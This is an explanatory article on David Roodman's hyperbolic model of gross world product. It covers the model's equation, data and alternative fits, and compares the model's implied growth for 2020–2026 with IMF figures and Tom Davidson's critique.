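# David Roodman's hyperbolic growth model and world economic growth since 2020

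## The model and how well it fitted history up to 2019

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product, usually adjusted for differences in price levels between countries (purchasing power parity). GWP has grown faster as it has grown larger. Its earliest doublings probably took millennia, while the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

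David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a statistical model of that acceleration. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted it to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When the fitted model is run forward from 2019, GWP becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median year. He explained the work to general readers in a blog post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

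### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same as it gets larger. Money at 2 percent interest takes 35 years to double and another 35 to double again. In hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls "superexponential", the percentage rate rises with the quantity's size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

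The table shows how many years each of three quantities takes to reach a given size. All three start at 100 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. B is the scale effect, the exponent that sets how strongly the growth rate rises with size.

| | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (B = 0) | 35 | 69 | 104 | 139 | never |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 29 | 48 | 62 | 71 | 91 |
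| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 25 | 38 | 44 | 47 | 50 |

A doubling in size doubles the growth rate if B is 1, but raises it by nearly half if B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP. Earlier work had often found or assumed values near 1, and some critics of hyperbolic growth tested that value. In a comment on the online essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that the substantive question is whether B is above zero, because the formula eventually reaches infinity with any positive value.

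At least one earlier extrapolation of this kind has done poorly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. But as Roodman pointed out in 2020, population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

### The growth equation

In its informal version the model is one line:

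growth rate of GWP = sYᴮ + δ + random shock

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The first term, sYᴮ, is the part of growth that comes from reinvestment. People put some of what they produce into tools, skills, children and new ideas, which let them produce more later. The constant s sets how much growth this yields, and B sets how strongly that growth increases with the size of the economy. The second term, δ, is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on size; a negative value means productive capacity wears out. The shock covers everything else, such as a plague or an invention that comes early.

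Economists usually explain why growth would speed up with size by noting that an idea, unlike a drill bit or a farm plot, can be used by everybody at once. Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills would by itself double output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

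The full model, which Roodman wrote as a stochastic differential equation (an equation for change over time with randomness at every instant), is:

dYₜ = (sYₜ¹⁺ᴮ + δYₜ) dt + σ√(Yₜ · Yₜ¹⁺ᴮ) dWₜ

The left side is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The first bracket contains the same two terms as before, multiplied by Y to give dollars instead of percentages. In the last term, dWₜ is a tiny random step, up or down, and σ scales it. A shock in this model affects later growth, not just one year's figure. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and a lucky century speeds up growth in all the centuries after it. Roodman criticizes earlier statistical work, including the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population, for leaving out this lasting effect.

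Roodman chose the form of the random term partly for convenience. It makes the model related to one used in finance for interest rates, and gives the probabilities an exact formula. The drawback is that B governs the size of the shocks as well as the growth rate, and he warns that the fit may misjudge how random economic history is. The estimates below support that warning, since they imply that a typical one-year shock was about 0.5 percent of output in 10,000 BCE and about 5 percent in 1950. In his own data, annual growth from 1951 to 2019 ranged only from −0.7 to 7.3 percent. Real output has been much steadier from year to year than the model allows, and the model's range of possible futures is correspondingly wide.

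### The data

The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The first number is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived not far above that level until about 1800, so changes in GWP before then mostly reflect changes in population.

For population up to 1400, Roodman relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such estimates draw on ancient censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For income per person, Roodman uses Maddison's values for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onward, and growth rates from the International Monetary Fund after 2010. He fills the gaps before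 1500 by assuming that income moved with population. As a result, his income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that the Black Death left European survivors better off. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, a current series that also rests on Maddison's work, goes back only to the year 1.

The guesswork matters less than one might expect. Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He then refitted the model twice, once with all the figures lowered and once with them raised, changing the ancient figures far more than the recent ones. The median explosion year (the date by which half of the model's paths have reached infinity) moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively.

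The choice of modern data matters more. Annual figures exist from 1950, but in his preferred fit Roodman kept only one per decade, plus 2019. In the model, the next step depends only on the present level of GWP, but real economies have business cycles, in which a boom tends to give way to a slower year. Annual data would include that pattern only for the recent period, when GWP is high, and this could make the fitted link between size and growth too weak. The median shifts by a quarter of a century depending on whether one accepts this argument.

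| First observation | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | one per decade | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | one per decade | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |

Roodman only "mildly" prefers the last row. He starts in 10,000 BCE because he doubts that the same constants apply before and after humans developed language.

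### The preferred estimates

In the preferred fit, s is 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ and B is 0.552. The estimate of δ is so close to zero that it hardly matters after ancient times. With these values, the equation gives growth of about 0.016 percent a year at the output level of 10,000 BCE and 0.56 percent at that of 1820. A statistical test firmly rejects the exponential alternative, in which s is zero.

A path that starts from GWP in 2019 has about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinity. In the blog post, Roodman gives the median year for reaching infinity as 2047, plus or minus 16 years. The margin is the uncertainty in the estimate of the median, not the range of dates at which individual paths explode.

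Roodman posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so catalogues now list it as Roodman (2026), but the text is still dated June 15, 2020, and the data still end in 2019. Roodman made the median forecast of 2047 before the pandemic's effect on output was known and did not revise it for the new posting. An earlier version from 2020 has a differently worded abstract but the same median.

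### How surprising history was, given the model

The model gives a distribution of possible outcomes for each date. The percentile of the actual figure is the share of those outcomes that lie below it, so a figure at the 95th percentile is higher than 95 percent of them.

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weak test of the model, because he had fitted it to the same GWP series and because the simulated histories soon spread very far apart. In one of the 20 that he plotted for the blog post, output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE.

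Roodman's other test is harder to pass. For each observation from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths from the previous observation to that date, and found the actual value's percentile among the simulated values. For 1820, for example, he used data through 1700 and simulated paths from there. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the next.

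GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the fits for those years already included the early industrial revolution. Recent values are low, but Roodman is inconsistent about when the low run began. In the blog post he counts four low values since 1990, while in the paper he describes the observations since 1960 as low. When he instead measured every percentile with the preferred estimates, they fell steadily from 1960 on.

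The preferred estimates match the blog post's dating more closely. The table below compares the growth rate that the equation gives at the start of each decade, without shocks, with the average growth in Roodman's data.

| Period | Equation (percent a year) | Actual (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
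| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

During the postwar boom, the world economy grew much faster than the model predicted. After 1980 it grew more slowly than predicted, and by the 2010s the model's growth rate was well over 1.5 times the actual rate. The model was overpredicting growth even on data used to fit it, and its rate for the 2020s was higher still. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, later cited this overshoot in criticizing the forecast.

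### What Roodman concludes

Roodman reported these failures himself, and he does not think that output will become infinite. He gives several reasons why the equation must break down before then. It assumes that each innovation spreads around the world instantly, whereas real delays would leave GWP very large but finite. It holds investment rates fixed, though people would change their behavior as the economy sped up. It also leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman tested a related model with several inputs, and when he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output took off and then collapsed to zero.

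Roodman does conclude that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. Robert Solow's 1950s model, the starting point for most of that theory, produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. If output instead feeds back into every input, steady growth is almost impossible, because the economy either speeds up or decays. The obvious objection is that income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman accepts this but finds no equally simple theory to explain it. Population growth might be the steadying force, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. He therefore thinks it hard to rule out that the steady growth is a pause of a century or two.

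If the long-run pattern continues, Roodman expects "some sort of economic explosion", most plausibly through artificial intelligence. He is unsure whether it will continue. In his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He uses the hyperbolic model to supplement conventional forecasts of slow growth. Giving it even a small weight makes very extreme outcomes a good deal more likely than they would be under those forecasts alone.

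## What the model implied for growth in the 2020s

At the world's 2019 level of output, the preferred fit implies growth of about 7 percent a year, roughly twice the average of the 2010s. Roodman did not publish year-by-year growth forecasts, so the forecasts below are new calculations from his published estimates unless the text credits them to someone. They show what the fitted equation implies, not what he expects to happen.

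### The starting growth rate

At the 2019 level of GWP, the model implies growth of 7.1 percent a year, while actual growth that year was 2.9 percent in the same data. GWP was 73,640 billion dollars at 1990 prices. Raising that to the power B (0.552) gives about 486, and multiplying by s (1.47 × 10⁻⁴) gives 0.071. The wear-and-tear term δ lowers the growth rate by only about 0.003 of a percentage point.

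The two figures differ so much because the equation predicts growth from the level of GWP, not from how fast GWP has been growing. It gives the same forecast for a $73.6 trillion economy whether that economy got there after a boom or a slump. With B at 0.552, the predicted growth rate doubles each time GWP rises 3.5-fold. In 1980, GWP was $20.0 trillion and the predicted rate was 3.5 percent. By 2019, GWP was 3.7 times as large and the predicted rate had doubled, but actual growth was no faster than it had been around 1980.

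Recent growth influences the forecast weakly and indirectly, through the estimates of s and B. The preferred fit uses 35 observations, each the change from one data point to the next, and only seven end after 1950. The other 28 cover the rise from almost no growth in 10,000 BCE. Even with less weight on the ancient figures, seven observations of fairly flat growth do little to offset that rise.

### The median path from 2020 to 2026

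A growth rate at one moment is not yet a forecast, because the rate rises as GWP rises and random shocks push it around. Roodman handles both by working with a different variable, X = Y⁻ᴮ, which shrinks as GWP grows and hits zero when GWP becomes infinite. With his estimates, and leaving out a term too small to matter this century, X follows

dX = −0.0000723 dt + √(0.00000635 X) dW

where dt and dW mean the same as before. X stood at 0.00207 in 2019. It falls by the same amount each year on average, and at that pace it would reach zero in a little under 29 years, which fits the published median explosion year of 2047.

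When X falls by the same amount each year, growth in GWP accelerates. The yearly drop is 3.5 percent of X at the start but 4.2 percent by 2025, because X has become smaller. Each 1 percent fall in X raises GWP by about 1.8 percent. The table converts the median of X back into dollars, and the growth column shows how much that median rises each year.

| Year | Growth of the median (percent) | Median GWP (trillion 1990 dollars) | Median GWP relative to 2019 | 90% range relative to 2019 |
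|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8 | 78.7 | 1.07 | 0.90 to 1.3 |
| 2021 | 7.1 | 84.2 | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.5 |
| 2022 | 7.4 | 90.5 | 1.23 | 0.91 to 1.7 |
| 2023 | 7.7 | 97.4 | 1.32 | 0.93 to 2.0 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 105.3 | 1.43 | 0.95 to 2.3 |
| 2025 | 8.4 | 114.1 | 1.55 | 0.98 to 2.6 |
| 2026 | 8.8 | 124.2 | 1.69 | 1.02 to 3.1 |

In the model's median projection, GWP in 2025 is 55 percent above its 2019 level. If the world economy had kept growing at its 2010s average of 3.6 percent a year, GWP would have been 24 percent above that level.

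The first entry, 6.8 percent, is slightly below the 7.1 percent computed above because of the shocks. An economy that loses 10 percent and then gains 10 percent ends up 1 percent smaller, so random ups and downs keep the median below what the average growth rate alone would produce. Without shocks, the equation would give 7.5 percent growth in 2020 and infinite output around 2044.

The median path doubles GWP from its 2019 level by 2028, a span of nine years, whereas the previous doubling took 19. Its growth passes 10 percent a year in 2029. Roodman's blog post provides a rough check on these figures. He extends a smooth curve through the whole historical series and gets $500 trillion in 2037, compared with about $480 trillion on the median path calculated here.

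### How wide the range is

For 2020, the model's 90% range for the change in world output runs from a fall of about 9.5 percent to a rise of about 27 percent. The model gives roughly a one in four chance that the world economy would shrink that year, even though it includes no information about the pandemic. For 2025, the range runs from slightly below the 2019 level of output to 2.6 times that level.

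These ranges come from the random term in the equation for X. Each year, the variance of X (the square of its standard deviation) grows by 0.00000635 times the current value of X. After one year the standard deviation is about 0.00011, roughly one and a half times the yearly fall of 0.0000723, so chance matters more than the trend in any single year. The trend matters more over longer periods because the total fall grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of time. After six years the expected fall is 0.00043 and the standard deviation is 0.00027. The ranges in the table also include a small correction because the distribution of X is not quite symmetric around its mean.

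In the model, a typical one-year shock was about 10 percent of output at the 2019 level, twice its size in 1950 and larger than any swing in the postwar data. The width of the range is therefore a poor guide to how much the modern world economy varies.

The range also extends much further above the median than below it. A lucky early year raises GWP, which raises growth in every later year, while an unlucky one slows later growth. A tiny share of paths explode almost at once, which makes the average across paths infinite at every date, so the forecast has to use medians and percentiles.

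These calculations treat s, B and the other parameters as known exactly, but these parameters are estimates with sizable errors. For his own charts, Roodman drew a slightly different set of parameters for every simulated path. Doing the same here would widen the ranges, but calculating by how much requires the correlations between the errors, which the published tables do not include.

### How much depends on the choice of fit

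The 7 percent figure comes from Roodman's preferred fit. The three other versions he reports start from quite different growth rates, but all four use the same 2019 level of GWP.

| First observation | Data after 1950 | Observations (ending after 1950) | Starting growth (percent a year) | Median GWP in 2025 relative to 2019 | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 100 (69) | 5.0 | 1.36 | 2060 |
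| 1 million BCE | one per decade | 38 (7) | 8.5 | 1.66 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 97 (69) | 4.4 | 1.31 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | one per decade | 35 (7) | 7.1 | 1.55 | 2047 |

The number of postwar observations affects the forecast most. With annual data, about 70 percent of the observations come from a period in which the world economy grew nearly fourteenfold without any lasting rise in its growth rate, which lowers B and therefore the forecast. Roodman's business-cycle argument for using one observation per decade is reasonable but not conclusive, and anyone who rejects it should start from 4.4 or 5.0 percent. Even those fits imply faster growth than in the 2010s, so the model implies some acceleration in the 2020s either way, and the choice affects only its size.

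The forecast also depends on when the data end. As part of a check on the ancient figures, Roodman refitted the preferred version to data ending in 2000, which gave a scale effect of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. The explosion was then 28 years from the end of the data, compared with 31 years in the fit ending in 2000.

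He also fitted the model to world population and to GWP per person. For population, the estimates imply starting growth of 1.2 percent a year, almost exactly the average of the 2010s, and a median explosion year of 2175. For GWP per person, they imply about 7.6 percent a year, against an actual 2.4 percent in the 2010s, and an explosion in 2028. The high GWP forecast therefore seems to go wrong on income per person, not population. But this is weak evidence, because Roodman thinks the model suits GWP better than the other two series, and his fit for income per person is poor. The median path for income per person explodes before 6600 BCE when started from its value in 10,000 BCE.

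### When the model reaches infinity, and when it reaches 30 percent growth

The published 95% confidence range for the median explosion year, 2031 to 2063, reflects how imprecisely the historical data determine the model's parameters. A longer and more accurate record would narrow it.

A second range shows how widely individual paths scatter around the median. Roodman derives a formula for the share of paths that have exploded by any given date. With the preferred estimates, the 5th percentile is about 2039 and the 95th is about 2059. This spread comes from future shocks, so it would remain even if the parameters were known perfectly. On the same estimates, the chance of an explosion is less than one in ten million by 2030 and about 1 in 600 by 2035. The absence of an explosion in the 2020s would therefore be no evidence against the model, but whether growth speeds up this decade would test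 it.

Neither range accounts for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form, a limitation Roodman notes about his own simulations. The medians of the four fits run from 2041 to 2073, which gives some idea of how much the choice of data adds to the uncertainty, but all four fits use the same equation.

Growth of 30 percent a year is a more practical milestone than infinity, since an economy could in principle reach it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at that rate, about ten times the recent one. In his runs of Roodman's model, the median date for the first such year is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. When the parameters are held at their best estimates, the 80 percent range for the explosion year is 2041 to 2056, about half as wide. Davidson's runs probably varied the parameters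 too, as Roodman's do.

The projected jump from 3 to 30 percent growth within a few decades follows from the shape of the historical series. Davidson points out that in Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A curve fitted to that pattern will put the next one within decades, and the preferred fit already showed growth of more than 7 percent by 2019.

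## World growth since 2020 and where it falls in the model's range

By 2025 the world economy was about 19 percent larger than in 2019, whereas the median path of Roodman's preferred fit had it 55 percent larger. Actual GWP was therefore 23 percent below the median path. This put it at about the 18th percentile of the model's outcomes, which is low but well inside the 90 percent range. Annual growth has also been far steadier than the model implies, and it has not sped up.

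### Which measure of output to use

A haircut costs much less in India than in the United States, so converting output at market exchange rates understates how much India produces. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this.

A fair test of the model requires PPP totals. Maddison's figures are in 1990 PPP dollars, and Roodman extended them to 2019 with International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth rates that weight countries by their output at PPP. The IMF still publishes those rates, so the comparison can continue past 2019 using the same measure.

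World output totals at market exchange rates usually grow more slowly than totals at PPP, because they give less weight to poorer countries, many of which are growing fast. India, for example, makes up roughly 8 percent of world output at PPP but about half that at market rates. When India grows 7 percent, it adds nearly 0.6 percentage points to world growth at PPP and 0.3 at market rates. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a separate overview for each measure.

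The World Bank's headline figures use market exchange rates. It estimated growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, according to nl4worldbank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, while the IMF's latest estimate is 3.5 percent. The gap may be partly because the World Bank made its estimate earlier. According to the same article, output per person in 2025 was 10 percent above its level just before the pandemic. World population grew by 5 or 6 percent over those years, so total output at market exchange rates rose by about 16 percent. Using 16 percent instead of 19 percent would put the world at about the 15th percentile of the model's range, not the 18th.

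### Growth from 2020 to 2026

| Year | World growth (percent) | GWP relative to 2019 | Median path relative to 2019 | Gap (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7 | 0.97 | 1.07 | −9 |
| 2021 | 6.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 | −9 |
| 2022 | 3.7 | 1.08 | 1.23 | −12 |
| 2023 | 3.5 | 1.11 | 1.32 | −16 |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 1.15 | 1.43 | −20 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 1.19 | 1.55 | −23 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.69 | −27 |

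The growth rates for 2025 and 2026 are the IMF's October 2026 figures, reported in the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The 2024 rate comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). The 2020 to 2023 rates are approximate and come from earlier IMF editions, and the IMF often revises past years by a few tenths of a point. If all four of these rates were 0.2 points too high, cumulative growth to 2025 would be about 18 percent, and its percentile would fall by less than one point.

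World output fell much more in 2020 than in any other year since 1950. The previous worst year in Roodman's data was 2009, when output shrank by 0.7 percent. The rebound in 2021 was the fastest growth since 1973, but growth over the two years averaged only 1.8 percent a year. It then settled between 3.3 and 3.7 percent.

The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. By the end of 2021, GWP was 9 percent below the median path. Most of the remaining gap opened between 2022 and 2025, when there was no global recession. If the world economy had grown by 3.5 percent in both 2020 and 2021, GWP in 2025 would still have been 21 percent below the median path.

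### The AI boom and the energy shock of 2026

War in the Middle East has disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and the IMF assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41 percent more than in 2025. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that strong investment in AI is offsetting this energy shock and keeping growth above 3 percent. The IMF has barely changed its forecast for world growth in 2026, which was 3.1 percent in April, 3.0 in July and 3.1 again in October.

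Growth has held up partly because of AI, but the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far* also credits rapid adjustment in energy markets, government support and better economic policy in many developing countries.

The gains from the boom are concentrated in a few places. According to the Associated Press, the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The IMF expects 32 countries to produce 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 countries in its April forecast. South Korea, a major chip exporter, should grow by 3.3 percent in 2026, while the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia should shrink as a group. According to the IMF, growth is shifting between countries depending on their exposure to the war and to AI.

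The kind of growth the boom produces matters for Roodman's model. Building a data center, like building anything else, adds to output in the year of construction, but growth accelerates in the model because reinvestment raises what the economy can produce afterwards. Hou (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a Chinese summary of the October report, relays the IMF's view that AI has so far mainly raised demand, and that it remains to be seen whether productivity gains will turn this into an increase in supply.

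World totals show no reacceleration so far. Growth averaged 3.5 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, almost the same as the 3.6 percent average of the 2010s, and the IMF forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) described its projections for both years as "well under prepandemic averages".

The best sign that growth has strengthened somewhat is that the IMF raised its estimate of 2025 growth from 3.2 percent in October 2025 to 3.5 percent a year later. World growth in 2026 would presumably have been higher without the war, so AI may have contributed to growth without this showing in the total. But these differences are tenths of a percentage point, while the model's preferred fit implies growth of 7.8 percent a year at the 2025 level of GWP.

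### Where the record falls in the range

The next table gives two percentiles for each year, calculated from Roodman's preferred estimates. The first is for that year's growth alone, starting from the previous year's actual GWP. The second is for the total change in GWP since 2019.

| Year | Percentile of the year's growth | Percentile of total growth since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 18 |
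| 2021 | 50 | 25 |
| 2022 | 38 | 24 |
| 2023 | 37 | 22 |
| 2024 | 36 | 19 |
| 2025 | 36 | 18 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 35 | 16 |

A single bad year put GWP at the 18th percentile in 2020. The rebound lifted it to the 25th, but subsequent growth of about 3.5 percent a year had brought it back to the 18th by 2025.

None of the years after 2020 looks unusual by itself. Growth of 3.5 percent is about 4 points below what the model's median implies for a single year, but a typical one-year shock in the model is about 10 points. Several misses in the same direction are more unusual than a single miss, so the second column falls faster than the first from 2022 on.

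The result hardly depends on which of Roodman's four fits one uses. Under the other three, the 2025 level is at about the 21st percentile. The two fits to annual data start from slower growth, so the shortfall in actual output is smaller, but their typical shocks are only 5 or 6 percent of output, so a shortfall of a given size is less likely. The two effects nearly cancel. Allowing for errors in the estimated parameters would probably move the 2025 level somewhat closer to the middle of the model's range.

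### Real growth is too steady for the model

The percentiles for single years from 2022 on all lie between 35 and 38, which is suspiciously close together. If the model described the world well, there would be some years of 15 or 20 percent growth and some deep contractions. Growth in 2021 was the fastest in almost half a century, but it was only a median year by the model's standards. World output would have had to shrink by almost 10 percent in 2025 for that year's growth to fall below the model's 90% range.

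In Roodman's annual data for 1951 to 2019, the standard deviation of growth is about 1.4 percentage points. It is only about 3 points for the six years to 2025, even though they include the pandemic and its rebound. The preferred fit implies a standard deviation of about 10 points.

Under the model, the chance of growth between 2.5 and 4.5 percent was about 7 percent in any one year from 2022 to 2025. Growth fell in that band all four years, which had a probability of roughly 1 in 40,000. Choosing the band after seeing the data exaggerates how unlikely this was, but growth was also in the band every year from 2011 to 2019.

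GWP in 2025 is as high as the 18th percentile in large part because the model's shocks are large. If the model had the same median path but shocks as small as those in the postwar data, GWP in 2025 would be far below the 90% range.

Roodman had already found this kind of problem when he tested whether the percentiles of past observations under each fit were evenly spread and independent. The two fits to annual data failed both tests. For the 10,000 BCE version, a spread that uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 times if the model were right. The dependence between successive percentiles was also too strong to be explained by chance. The narrow range of postwar growth rates probably explains much of the uneven spread.

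The preferred fit passes the first test, but Roodman cautions that it may do so only because its sample is smaller, which makes a failure harder to detect. It fails the second test, with a probability of 0.7 percent. Growth since 2020 has again fallen at low percentiles, as it did in earlier decades.

In 2021 the world economy rebounded, making up its losses within a year. The model lacks this kind of business-cycle pattern. The rebound supports Roodman's worry about annual data, but it also suggests that the model overstates the lasting effect of a shock like the pandemic.

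### The explosion year keeps moving back

The median explosion year was 2031 in the fit to data ending in 2000 and had already moved to 2047 in the preferred fit. Putting the 2025 level of GWP into the unchanged preferred fit gives 2050, and using the IMF's forecast for 2026 gives 2051.

The fit to data ending in 2000 has different parameters as well as a different starting level of GWP, and both affect these dates. The next table isolates the effect of the starting level by using the preferred fit throughout.

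| Starting year | Median explosion year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2068 | 118 |
| 1960 | 2052 | 92 |
| 1970 | 2040 | 70 |
| 1980 | 2037 | 57 |
| 1990 | 2038 | 48 |
| 2000 | 2041 | 41 |
| 2010 | 2043 | 33 |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 |
| 2025 | 2050 | 25 |

The postwar boom brought the projected date forward by three decades, but the date has moved later since 1980, as growth has stayed below the model's rate. About six years of the shift from 2031 to 2047 come from slow growth between 2000 and 2019, and the other ten come from the change in the estimated parameters. Refitting the model with data through 2025 would probably push the date beyond 2050, because another six years of modest growth at a high level of GWP would tend to lower the estimated scale effect.

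Any growth in GWP shortens the remaining wait until the explosion. That wait has fallen from 28 years to 25 since 2019, but six years have passed, so the date has slipped by three years, to 2050. The world economy would now have to grow by about 7.6 percent a year to keep the date there. At 3 percent, the date slips by about seven months every year.

### When 3 percent growth would leave the range

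If growth matches the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and then stays at 3 percent, GWP would drop below the model's 90% range in about 2036. It would then be around 1.65 times its 2019 level, compared with 5.5 times on the model's median path. If growth were instead 2.5 percent from 2026 on, GWP would drop below the range in 2034, and if it were 3.5 percent, in 2037.

The crossing comes late because the range widens quickly during the first few years. Later the median path rises so fast that even the lower edge of the range grows by more than 3 percent a year. Allowing for errors in the estimated parameters would delay the crossing.

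## Whether the record counts against the model

Growth since 2020 is moderate evidence against the preferred fit as a forecast for this decade. It is much weaker evidence against a later growth explosion, because most people who take that possibility seriously expect it to come from AI replacing human labor across the economy, which has not happened yet.

Few people seem to have tested the model on output after 2019, and Roodman does not do so in his 2026 posting of the paper. In the most detailed criticism, from 2021, Davidson compares the model's forecast for 2020 with growth in earlier decades. Later work mostly discusses explosive growth in general or uses other models.

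### Output is still inside the 90% range

GWP in 2025 was within the model's forecast range, at about the 18th percentile. The simplest defense of the model is that a probabilistic forecast fails only when the outcome falls outside its range, but this range excludes very little. GWP would have been outside it in 2025 only if the world economy had shrunk slightly over six years or grown by more than 17 percent a year. Almost any ordinary forecast would have passed the same test.

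A fairer test is whether a rival forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 expected growth of 3.4 percent a year, slightly below the 2010s average, with a standard deviation of 5 to 10 percent on the six-year total. The central estimate would then be 22 percent growth in GWP from 2019 to 2025. GWP actually grew 19 percent, while Roodman's median path had it growing 55 percent. The rival forecast would have given the actual outcome about seven times the probability that Roodman's model did if its standard deviation was 5 percent, and about four times if it was 10 percent.

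Someone who gave the two forecasts equal odds in 2019 should now give Roodman's model a probability of roughly 12 to 20 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent should now be at 2 or 3 percent. The six years of data count substantially against the model but do not rule it out.

The six-year total doesn't reflect how steady growth was from year to year. If the rival's uncertainty is spread evenly over the six years, the rival made the actual sequence of annual growth rates more than 100 times as likely as Roodman's model did. Most of that advantage comes from the model's oversized shocks rather than its forecast of faster growth. But smaller shocks would not fix the model. If it had the same median path but a standard deviation of only 10 percent on the six-year total, the rival would have made that total about 30 times as likely as the model did, instead of 4 times.

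The rival model's range of forecasts can also be too narrow. If its standard deviation for a single year were 1.4 percentage points, as in the data for 1951 to 2019, growth in 2020, when output fell, would have been more than four standard deviations below its forecast. Its advantage on the annual figures would then shrink to about 2 to 1.

### The model starts from the wrong growth rate

Davidson's main criticism in 2021 was that the model does not account for recent growth rates. The model puts growth in 2020 at about 7 percent, while the richest economies had been growing by about 2 percent. The growth rate must double 1.8 times to go from 2 to 7 percent, and another 1.8 times to reach 24 percent. Measured in doublings, the model's growth rate for 2020 is therefore already halfway from 2 to 24 percent.

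It is also the slow half. In the fitted equation without shocks, the growth rate g is sYᴮ, which means that 1/g falls by B every year. The time needed to go from one growth rate to a higher one is therefore

years = (1/g₁ − 1/g₂) / B

With B at 0.552, going from 2 to 7 percent takes about 65 years, while going from 7 to 24 percent takes about 18.

Davidson forced the model to start from lower growth in 2020 and recorded the median year in which growth first reached 30 percent. The last column of the table is a rough check using the formula above.

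| Growth in 2020 | Davidson's median date for 30 percent growth | Date without shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent (as fitted) | 2043 | 2040 |
| 3.5 percent | about 2075 | 2066 |
| 2 percent | about 2110 or later | 2105 |

The date in the last row depends on the method. Scaling the model's growth down by the same factor at every step gives 2110. A second method gives dates from 2120 to 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

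The 3.5 percent row is the better comparison for a model of GWP, since the world economy grew at that average rate over the previous 20 years. The 2 percent figure leaves out the faster growth of poorer countries that are catching up. That catch-up cannot last forever, though, so 3.5 percent may be a high baseline for a forecast that runs to 2075.

Davidson put more weight on the adjusted versions of the model than on the original, especially for the next few decades, but he did not claim that these adjustments improve it. They may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow for temporary reasons.

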